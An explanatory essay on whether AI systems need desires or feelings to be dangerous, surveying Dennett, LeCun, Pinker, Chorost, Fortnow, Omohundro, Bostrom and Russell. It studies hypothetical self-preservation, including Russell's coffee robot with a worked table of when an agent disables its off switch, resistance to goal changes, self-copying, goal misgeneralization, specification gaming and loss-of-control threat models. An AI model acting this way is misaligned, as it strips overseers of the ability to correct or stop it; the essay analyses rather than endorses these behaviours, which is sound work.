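# Does an AI System Need Desires or Emotions to Be Dangerous? The Comparison with Viruses and Nanotechnology

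## What is being asked, and what do "desire," "emotion" and "loss of control" mean?

The question is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do serious harm that nobody can stop, even if it wants nothing and feels nothing. Most people first meet this question through films such as *The Terminator*, in which a machine becomes self-aware and attacks humans. A reassuring reply is that software has no wishes or hatred, and so has no reason to attack anyone. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have defended more careful versions of this reply. Many other researchers think a machine needs neither awareness nor hatred to be dangerous, and some point to viruses, which have neither and have killed millions of people.

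The cognitive scientist Jim Davies made that case in *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, 2016). Headlines at the time suggested that Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking feared self-aware machines. Davies pointed out that their warnings never mentioned consciousness, and that in news stories journalists almost always brought it up themselves. He thought people probably bring it up because they can't imagine anything as complicated as taking over the world happening without conscious thought. Yet humans recognize scenes and put sentences together without consciously working out how.

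Davies pointed to viruses as a real example of something dangerous that has no consciousness or intelligence. Viruses don't plan, however, and for a danger that does, Davies used a hypothetical case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a very intelligent AI whose only goal is to make paper clips seizes the world's resources because nothing else matters to it. Davies claimed only that keeping an AI unconscious is a different task from keeping it harmless, and left open the possibility that consciousness comes with very high intelligence or is even necessary for it.

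### Feeling, wanting and steering

Much of the disagreement arises because words such as "desire" have several meanings. Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A felt desire is a want that the system experiences. A functional goal is an outcome that a system's behavior reliably steers toward, whether or not the system feels anything.

"Emotion" is harder to define, because in everyday use it covers both a feeling and its effects on behavior. Someone who is afraid of a dog feels dread, but also watches the dog, tenses up and looks for a way out. An emotion-like state is an internal state that shapes behavior as an emotion would, whether or not the system feels anything.

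A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room gets too cold and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. The thermostat has a functional goal in a very minimal sense, but hardly anyone believes that it feels the cold.

A chess program steers much more impressively. If its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another, often one that its programmers never thought of. It doesn't need to enjoy winning to do this. A programmer could also add a number that goes up whenever the program loses a piece and makes it play more cautiously while the number is high. This would be an emotion-like state, a crude nervousness, but it wouldn't imply that the program felt anxious.

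A person playing chess usually steers the game toward a win, feels a wish to win, gets nervous, and has the experience of sitting there. Even in people, these can occur separately to some extent. For example, a driver can steer around a pothole while thinking about dinner. But because they usually occur together in people, it is natural to assume that they can't occur separately.

### Dennett's test for desire

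The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the chess program does want to win, and that the only test is whether treating it as wanting to win predicts what it will do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) also described two other ways of predicting behavior. From the physical stance, you work out what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its maker intended, which is how you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

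The intentional stance is for cases where both of those are impractical. You treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. A human opponent can't predict a chess computer's next move by tracing currents through its chips, but can narrow dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones by assuming that the computer wants to win. In Dennett's example, the computer won't take your knight, because it knows that it would then lose a rook and it doesn't want that.

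Dennett argued that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of a system's behavior, the system has beliefs and desires in the full sense of the words, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it really has them.

This seems to include far too much. Dennett gave the example of a lectern, which we could describe as wanting above all to stay at the center of the civilized world and believing that it is already there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answered that we learn nothing from this that we didn't already know, whereas the intentional stance often lets us predict what people, animals and computers will do when no other method is practical.

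Robert Nozick, another philosopher, raised a harder problem. Suppose Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need to talk about human desires, so would those desires exist only from the point of view of less intelligent observers? Dennett said no. The Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares, but they would miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett held that this pattern is a real feature of the world, and that we can capture it only by talking about beliefs and desires.

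The thermostat sits at the bottom of this scale. Dennett granted it a handful of beliefs and fewer desires, but noted that it has no concept of heat. The same device, connected to different equipment, would regulate the water in a tank. Engineers could give it a camera to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop for boiler fuel. Each addition would make it harder to say that the device is doing anything other than keeping this room warm. On Dennett's view, then, desire comes in degrees of richness, and no step along the scale requires inner experience to appear.

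People who accept the general approach still disagree about how much desire to attribute to simple machines. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* gives a definition close to Dennett's, in which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. By that standard, the paper argues, the thermostat has no desire about the room, only about sending a signal when its thermometer reaches a certain reading. If the thermometer is in direct sunlight, the thermostat will cool a room that is already cool.

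The same goes for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It steers the pieces on a board toward a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches in general, or it would try to talk people into playing. This seems right, and a goal confined to a chessboard can't lead to much damage. But companies now sell AI agents that take written instructions on almost any subject, so AlphaZero's goal is a poor guide to how far theirs can reach.

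### Does real desire need feeling?

The obvious objection to Dennett is that the intentional stance shows only that a machine behaves as if it wanted something, whereas real desire is felt. On this view, going without water is bad for a thirsty person, and they go to the tap because they feel that it is bad, whereas nothing is bad for a thermostat in a cold room.

Dennett thought that trying to separate systems that really have desires from those we merely find it useful to describe that way would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision. His view is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks thirst is more a feeling than a pattern of behavior. The evidence from actual AI systems doesn't settle the question either. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examined the internal representations of language models (the systems behind chatbots) and their dispositions to act,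 and found the case for genuine beliefs and desires suggestive but not decisive.

Someone worried about danger can mostly set this argument aside. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, proposed a way to do so in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepts that it is highly controversial whether AI systems have minds, but he argues that there is clearly some sense in which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Researchers can define goals in that sense, without requiring a mind, and then study them.

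Chalmers imagined a "thought log" that would list a system's goals and judgments as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning the game, then 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then a new goal of making that move, then the move. None of these entries depends on whether the program feels anything. The third entry is an instrumental subgoal, which a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The thesis that very different goals lead to the same few subgoals, such as staying switched on, is called instrumental convergence.

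Such a log would be useful for safety because knowing which concepts are active inside a system is not enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans." A system that believes a war has started is also very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Logging of this kind is still more of a research program than a tool. The methods that Chalmers reviewed in early 2025 were better at finding belief-like states than goals.

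An AI system could harm people whether or not it is conscious, but consciousness may still matter a great deal for ethics, since we may have obligations to a system that can suffer. In *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)*, Bastian Rieck argued that the ethical questions depend on consciousness, while the questions about human survival do not.

At least one recent paper, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), dissents, arguing that AI we could prove to be non-conscious would lower the risk of human extinction. Part of the argument relies on the "utility monster," a being that gets so much more well-being from every resource than anyone else that simply maximizing total well-being would mean giving it everything. An AI that believed itself to be conscious might conclude that it was such a being, and that replacing humans was the right thing to do.

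The danger in this scenario comes from the system's false belief about itself, and a system with no experiences at all could hold the same belief and act on it. The paper also concedes that alignment problems and human misuse would remain in a world of provably non-conscious AI.

### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

An agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal. The chess program is an agent because it compares the positions that different moves would lead to. The thermostat follows one fixed rule without comparing anything, so it isn't an agent by this definition, although some writers use a looser one that includes thermostats and even bacteria. For borderline cases, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* sensibly suggests that we stop arguing about whether AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one.

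Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that shows how it can arise without anyone noticing. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to that spot" had predicted the same behavior. Someone using the intentional stance can therefore predict a system's behavior very well for a long time and still be wrong about its goal.

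More than 100 independent experts worked on that report, and its definition of loss of control is probably the closest thing to a standard one. It covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible." For this to happen, a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. Some of the capabilities the experts list, such as deception, sound mental, but they define deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they note that their definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious.

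Other definitions include less severe failures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That could include a failure that engineers fix the same day. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) favors the stricter definition for planning emergency responses, on the grounds that catastrophic cases need a different kind of urgency.

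These definitions are all about AI, so none fits a virus. The comparison needs a broader definition, in which people lose control of a process when it causes harm and they can no longer stop or correct it. Both a pandemic and a misaligned AI agent can meet that definition.

Misuse is a different problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the term for cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, though the system itself may work as designed. If a criminal has an AI system write malicious software, the desire behind the harm is the criminal's. Both sides of this debate can accept that misuse is dangerous, because their dispute is about harm that no human intended.

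In practice the two can overlap. Someone might release a highly autonomous system on purpose and then be unable to call it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes deliberate release under loss of control. It also covers a slower route, in which people passively hand control over to AI systems. The systems don't have to resist anyone on that route, so they may not need even a functional goal that conflicts with ours.

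### Two opposite uses of the comparison

Davies used viruses as a counterexample to the claim that a thing without desires can't escape human control. A single virus is enough to refute that claim, but the example doesn't show how likely an AI disaster is, or whether AI systems share the features that make viruses so hard to stop.

Skeptics can use the same kind of example to cast doubt on the danger from AI. Some people feared that self-copying nanomachines, which would have been as mindless as any virus, would consume the living world, a disaster known as gray goo, but this never happened. People have often had vivid fears about a new technology that came to nothing, and AI may be one more case. This is an argument about probability, and it doesn't show that danger requires desire. Someone can accept that viruses are dangerous without having desires and still doubt, because of nanotechnology,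 that AI will ever get out of control.

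## Why do some people think a machine without desires cannot be dangerous?

Some skeptics think it is impossible, not just unlikely, for a machine without desires to turn against people. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, meaning that it treats AI as a kind of thing it isn't. He wrote that AI hasn't been through billions of years of evolution, doesn't want anything, and is code that people build, own and control. It "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will."

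Those few sentences contain three arguments that other writers have made separately and more carefully: that drives such as ambition come from evolution, that wanting requires feeling, and that a machine's goals come from people. It helps to consider them one at a time, because someone can accept one and reject the others.

### Drives come from evolution

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which is why even very simple organisms have survival instincts. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank and reproduce, so we naturally expect a clever thing to want power. But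 AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, so LeCun and Zador concluded that they have no survival instinct or urge to dominate, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

LeCun and Zador supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They thought the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Their survey is brief and covers only a few species, but it is enough to show that intelligence and the urge to dominate can occur separately.

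Pinker had made much the same case in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he argued that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He wrote that despots and psychopathic killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate anyone.

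Neither version of the argument depends on machines being unconscious. LeCun and Zador said that even a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world. Pinker described motivation in general as a kind of feedback and control, so he can accept that machines have functional goals, but he denies that they would have our goals by default.

Many people who fear AI agree with this. Bostrom's paper-clip story only works if a very intelligent system can have a goal as pointless as making paper clips. The AI in it isn't ambitious or cruel, so Pinker's complaint about male psychology applies to *The Terminator* but not to Bostrom's story.

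Pinker also considered a worry closer to Bostrom's, that an AI might pursue one of its programmed goals, such as getting energy, so effectively that it would disregard another, such as human safety. He replied that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions, and that progress was slow enough for them to make corrections at every stage, as they had with table saws and space heaters. This is a separate argument about speed that doesn't involve evolution. It has also become weaker, because progress in AI since 2015 has been very fast.

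LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell debated in 2019 whether a system without evolved drives could still come to protect itself as a means to some other goal. Selection might also act on AI. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, accepted that machines lack human drives but suggested that an unfeeling system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies to preserve itself.

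### Wanting requires feeling

The science writer Michael Chorost thought that the problem with doomsday scenarios lies deeper, in the idea of a machine wanting anything at all. His argument in Slate's *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (2016) goes roughly like this:

- To threaten humanity, an AI would have to act independently, which includes finding ways around human resistance.
- Independent action requires wanting something, and wanting requires feeling.
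- Today's software feels nothing, so it can't threaten us.
- If a future AI did have feelings, people could reward and punish it, and it would have to develop a moral sense to get by in a world that humans dominate.

On this view we are safe either way. Chorost also thought that sensations give an animal a quick way of telling what is good for it, since eating feels good and hunger feels bad. Without sensations, he thought, nothing would push a system to do one thing rather than another. He expected computers to remain without feelings because they take in and send out bits and face no threats, whereas living things have had to cope with an extremely complex environment for billions of years.

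Chorost's example of a machine without feelings was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. He pointed out that it took no pleasure in winning and had no idea it was playing a game. That seems right, but AlphaGo still found ways around its opponent's resistance, as any good chess program does. On a very small scale, this is what Chorost thought a machine couldn't do without wanting something. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo partly by having it play against itself and strengthening the choices that led to wins. This form of reward worked even though, by Chorost's account, the system felt nothing.

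Chorost's argument works only if the meaning of "want" shifts between feeling a desire and having a functional goal. AlphaGo shows that a system can overcome resistance without feeling any desire. Chorost is right that a system needs a functional goal to act independently, but wrong that software has none.

Andreessen's essay has a similar problem. Before he compares AI to a toaster, he promises every child an AI tutor that is infinitely patient and compassionate. The scholar Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, called this a bait and switch, because Andreessen gives AI human virtues when he praises it but treats it as only code when someone worries about its vices. Andreessen presumably meant that the tutor would behave patiently, whether or not it felt patient. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but by the same reasoning a program could behave ruthlessly without feeling anything.

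Chorost could answer that AlphaGo doesn't act independently, since people start it and give it its task. He did point out that it can't decide it would rather play chess. AlphaGo does differ from a person in this way, but a system can do harm while pursuing a goal it didn't choose. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, gave an example in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (2016). Suppose engineers program a robot to follow a path to a destination, and to prioritize arriving over staying on the path. If something blocks its way, it will find another route, though it has no emotional attachment to getting there. If the obstacle is a person trying to stop it, the same program may take it around the person.

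A better defense of Chorost is that the rules of Go determine who has won. Outside a game, a system needs another way to rank outcomes, and in animals feelings help to provide one. Chorost is right that a system that ranks no outcome above any other won't resist much. But a number in memory or a written instruction can also provide a ranking, and AI agents already work from such instructions on tasks that have no score.

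Michael Shermer, a writer known for debunking pseudoscience, used Chorost's argument in *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017). He wrote that computers must have emotions if they will "want" to turn the world into paper clips. In the same column he quoted the engineer Alan Winfield's list of everything that would have to go wrong: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources "accidentally or maliciously," and nobody manages to switch it off. Winfield thought this improbable, and he may be right. But nothing on his list requires an emotion, since he allowed that the AI could consume resources by accident.

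The other half of Chorost's argument is about an AI that does have feelings. He expected it to start with very simple intuitions, such as that energy is good, and to become more moral as it learned to reason. He relied on the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that people who live together have to give each other reasons. If I claim more nuts than you, you will ask why, and eventually I will have to give you a real reason. Singer argued that over time this pushes a society to treat more and more people fairly. Chorost thought AIs would also become more moral because they would have to bargain with humans for goods and would face resistance if they behaved badly.

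People would have more influence over a system that responds to reward and punishment than over one that responds to nothing. But as Conn pointed out, any child knows that one way to stay out of trouble is not to get caught. A clever AI could learn the same lesson, and people can't punish harm they don't recognize. Conn also asked how we would survive the AI's early, violent stages, even if it became gentler later. And the AI would need to bargain with humans only as long as they had something it couldn't take.

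Chorost suggested creating feelings in robots by putting them in a "lethally complex" environment that would kill off the ineffective ones, while the successful ones passed their strategies on to their "children." LeCun and Zador argue that AI lacks a survival instinct because it never went through this kind of selection. Anyone who finds their argument convincing should be alarmed by Chorost's proposal.

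### The goals are ours

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow made an argument that doesn't depend on feelings. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to Fortnow, they say that AI has no desires of its own but that we can reason about it as though it did, and then treat it throughout the rest of the book as something that acts in its own interest.

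Fortnow thinks it is a mistake to attribute desires to AI. He argues that a computer follows simple instructions, and that although the results can be too complicated for anyone to understand, our confusion isn't evidence that the machine wants anything. If AI seems to pursue goals, that comes from how people trained it, so he concludes that there is no independent agency to fear. He worries more that people will misuse AI or trust it when they shouldn't, and he thinks we can work on those risks while continuing to develop the technology.

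He is right that complexity doesn't show agency, since the weather is very complicated and has no goals. He is also right that talk of what an AI "wants" can replace finding out how it works. Misuse and misplaced trust are serious dangers whatever we think about machine desires.

But tracing goal-directed behavior to training only explains its origin. It doesn't make the behavior easier to stop, just as knowing that ambition comes from genes and upbringing doesn't make an ambitious person easier to stop. One of Fortnow's readers asked in the comments whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, the reader argued, computation can produce things that at least strongly appear to have desires and goals.

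Fortnow used Rice's theorem to explain why programs can seem mysterious even though they only follow instructions. The theorem is, roughly, that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. It is also a reason not to take much comfort in the fact that a program only follows instructions. Engineers can prove that particular programs behave well, especially small ones, but knowing that a program follows its code isn't enough to know what it will do.

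A goal can be unsafe even if a human supplied it. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to reduce the number of customer complaints, and the agent makes the complaint form harder to find. The agent has pursued the manager's goal in a way the manager didn't want. Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose, which is harder to notice. This happened in the coin experiment, even though the researchers had designed the training themselves.

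Andreessen would add that people own and control AI. That is true of most software today, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, because the dispute is about whether people will stay in control. The toaster comparison doesn't support his case much either. Toasters start fires without being alive. They pose no threat to humanity because they can do very little and do nothing to stop people from unplugging them.

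Fortnow's worry about misplaced trust is also closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear than it first appears. Suppose a company gives an AI agent control of its servers, and the agent's functional goal differs slightly from what everyone assumed. Fortnow could describe this event as misplaced trust and Yudkowsky as misalignment.

### Where the two sides part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that confusion about words such as "want" does not explain the whole dispute. The study, first posted in December 2025, used several language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, between 2018 and 2026. It collected 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI could wipe out humanity, along with the premises behind each, and then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair to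 find where each disagreement began.

About 40 percent of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26 percent were about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts, 11 percent about values, and 4 percent about definitions. Factual claims made up a larger share of the premises, at nearly 39 percent. Koçak and colleagues describe the central question as design versus emergence, or whether AI is an artifact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, or a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what they can foresee.

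The figure for definitions may be too low because speakers on the podcast often did not state their definitions, and the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the models sorted the disagreements. Even so, the results suggest that people who agreed on what "desire" means would still disagree about AI.

One of LeCun's premises on the podcast was that social species have a built-in desire to dominate, and that people have little incentive to put one into machines. Koçak and colleagues compared his arguments with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven points of conflict, none of which involved LeCun's premise about dominance. The root disagreements were about whether AI will improve gradually enough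 for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the habit of inventing countermeasures after each new technology helps when there is no second chance.

Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether fears of AI are testable and whether they make sense. Andreessen finds it contradictory to imagine an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could make it go wrong. This objection has some merit, since a system able to outwit humanity would probably understand what its makers had meant. But Pinker insisted that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If he is right, a system could understand what people meant without having that as its goal.

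Five speakers argued that AI is safe because it lacks evolved drives, and eight argued that the real risk is human misuse. Twelve argued that a very capable AI could pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, and several of them added that it would protect itself and gather resources as a means to those goals. One pessimist agreed with LeCun and Zador that our instinct for self-preservation comes from evolution. But engineers can build many kinds of minds that evolution never produced, this speaker reasoned, so whether an AI protects itself will depend on how they design it, and they could get the design wrong.

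## Can a goal alone make a system protect itself and seek power?

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm unless people design them very carefully. His usual example was a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so it has a reason to keep people from turning it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this argument to friends, but that people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to argue against it.

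By the same logic, the robot has a reason to get computing power, which it needs, and money, which would help it buy chess books and hire chess tutors. Omohundro gave these examples in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), and added that a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing any one would matter less. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would end up with such tendencies, some good and some "quite disturbing."

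Omohundro called these tendencies "drives," meaning that a system will have them unless something counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word unhelpful because it suggests an urge that we feel and sometimes resist. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. On Bostrom's account, an AI would protect itself for a similar reason, because failing to do so would interfere with its goals.

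Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand. That makes its final goal hard to guess, but his instrumental convergence thesis implies that we can still predict some of its subgoals. He listed survival, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

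For software, keeping the same goal may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running. But if someone changes its goal from making paper clips to making staples, it will make staples instead. That would be a failure by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

Bostrom also described cases where the subgoals don't appear. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain, because it no longer needs to think much. An agent may not gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, and rivals of similar power complicate its choices. His most alarming conclusions are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. If its goal were to calculate digits of pi, it might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, and turn against them as soon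 as it expected to produce more without them.

### The coffee robot

Russell used an even simpler example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. To keep the example mild, suppose the robot can disable only its own off switch:

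- Delivering the coffee is worth 1.
- There is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers.
- Disabling the switch costs 0.01, perhaps because it takes a little time.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee nine times out of ten, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it disables the switch, it always delivers, and its expected value is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. An agent that picks the larger number will disable the switch. Nothing in this calculation represents a fear of death or a wish for power. The switch matters only because it could stop the coffee from arriving, as a locked door could.

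Penalizing the robot for touching the switch works only if the penalty is large enough relative to the value of the coffee. With a penalty of 0.2, disabling the switch yields only 0.79, so the robot leaves it alone. But if someone later raises the value of a delivery to 10 and keeps the same penalty, leaving the switch alone yields 9 and disabling it yields 10 − 0.21 = 9.79, so the robot disables it.

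The penalty can also fail to protect the switch even if the goal stays the same. If a delivery is worth 1 but the chance of a shutdown rises to 0.3, leaving the switch alone yields 0.7, while disabling it still yields 0.79. This is worrying because people are most likely to use the switch when something has gone wrong.

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
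| Delivery worth 1, no penalty | 0.90 | 0.99 | Disable |
| Delivery worth 1, penalty of 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | Leave alone |
| Delivery worth 10, penalty of 0.2 | 9.00 | 9.79 | Disable |
| Delivery worth 1, penalty of 0.2, shutdown chance 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.79 | Disable |

The robot disables the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the value of the delivery, is greater than the total it would lose by disabling it. The incentive therefore isn't inevitable. Without the penalty, a robot that expected a shutdown only once in a thousand trips would leave the switch alone, because it would lose more than it gained by disabling it. In Russell's version, the robot loses nothing by pressing the button, so any chance of a shutdown is enough.

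### The 2019 debate

In a 2019 Facebook post, LeCun shared the article he had written with Zador, and a long argument followed in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Russell gave his coffee example in the comments, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, asked LeCun to respond to it.

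LeCun said that he understood the argument, but that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them terrible objectives with no safeguards. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so you can then turn it off.

That is true of a single cup of coffee, but the robot still has the incentive until it delivers the cup, and many jobs never finish, such as keeping a website online. Even a limited goal may not end when it seems to. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recount them, because each check makes success slightly more certain. This happens only if the agent has nothing better to do and checking uses up nothing it cares about. A small penalty for extra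 effort would stop it, so LeCun's reply works for limited goals if designers remember to include something like that.

LeCun's main reply was that designers would include safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but he asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build them. Russell answered that companies deploy systems with bad objectives all the time, such as social media platforms that maximize clicks. LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had given an extremely powerful system the wrong objective and then had to replace it. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of engineers noticing a problem and correcting it, as they did when early jetliners lost their wings.

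I think the Facebook example supports Russell's doubt that companies will choose good objectives and LeCun's claim that they can fix bad ones. But it was an easy case, because a system that ranks posts doesn't plan around the engineers who might change it. LeCun proposed updating a machine's objective whenever problems appear, which he expected to be much easier than changing people because we can modify a machine directly. A system that is good at planning and has the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent that update, just as the coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch, so LeCun's remedy is good only as long as the system can't interfere with it.

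He made two further arguments. First, he said that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable. He used the example of a virus, though for the opposite purpose from Davies. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one, so he argued that something fairly simple could also destroy a brilliant machine. Second, he said that a machine built only to neutralize the first would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

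Specialists usually win at narrow tasks, but it's much less clear that stopping a rogue superintelligence is a narrow task, since the guardian would have to anticipate whatever its opponent might try. Zador similarly proposed well-armed "protector robots" that would stop other robots from killing people. Russell called this terrifying and joked that the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the guardians would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun replied that the guardians would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems but not people.

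Zador questioned whether getting rid of the human was the best plan. He argued that people would retaliate, so it would be very risky for any robot that wasn't all-powerful, and an all-powerful one could put a force field around its off switch instead. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one. Russell replied that he had only described the best plan in the example as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is an outcome researchers are trying to avoid.

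Zador's objection is a good answer to stories in which robots kill everybody, but it doesn't address the milder case in the table, where a robot attacks no one and still becomes impossible to switch off.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals influence behavior much less than built-in ones do. He asked why, if that were wrong, animals that live alone, such as orangutans, don't try to dominate each other. For the coffee robot, the strength of the subgoal of avoiding shutdown equals the chance of a shutdown times the value of the delivery. In the original example that is 0.1, which a modest penalty outweighs, so LeCun would be right in that case. When the delivery is worth 10, the subgoal is ten times as strong.

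Bengio summarized the disagreement as being about whether people can solve the problem of misalignment. He thought it was unclear that we could, though it seemed reasonable to think we would be able to in the future. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, and that Russell wouldn't accept even a 0.1 percent risk to humanity's survival. He also worried that even if safe designs exist, someone might release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity.

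Toward the end of the thread, LeCun pointed out that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained each system in advance to do well on some objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. Companies now sell agents that plan and act for themselves, so his point about autonomy is out of date. His point about training is still important, because training doesn't necessarily produce a system that, like Russell's robot, calculates the value of each option and picks the best one.

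### What the theorems do and don't show

After the debate, several people tried to replace intuitions about instrumental convergence with proofs. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They modeled the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward function that gives each state a score. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. They proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep more options open.

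This is roughly because the agent can reach only one state by shutting down and many others by staying on. If we know nothing about how the reward function scores those states, the best one is probably one the agent reaches by staying on.

The theorem concerns optimal behavior, the behavior that would earn the highest possible score. Training rarely produces optimal behavior, and a trained system may not be pursuing the score at all, as the coin experiment showed. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that this and other leading theorems fall well short of showing that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity.

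In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis differently. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, assumed that its desires were randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asked which of its choices we could predict.

Gallow first argued that even if resources would be useful to Sia, it doesn't follow that Sia would pursue them, though people often confuse the two claims. He wrote that being a billionaire might help him achieve his own ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, stockpiling resources would just delay the milk.

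For a one-off choice between any two actions, Gallow proved that random desires are just as likely to favor one as the other. But he did find three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are predictable.
- In many situations, Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.
- Sia is more likely to choose actions that lead to further choices.

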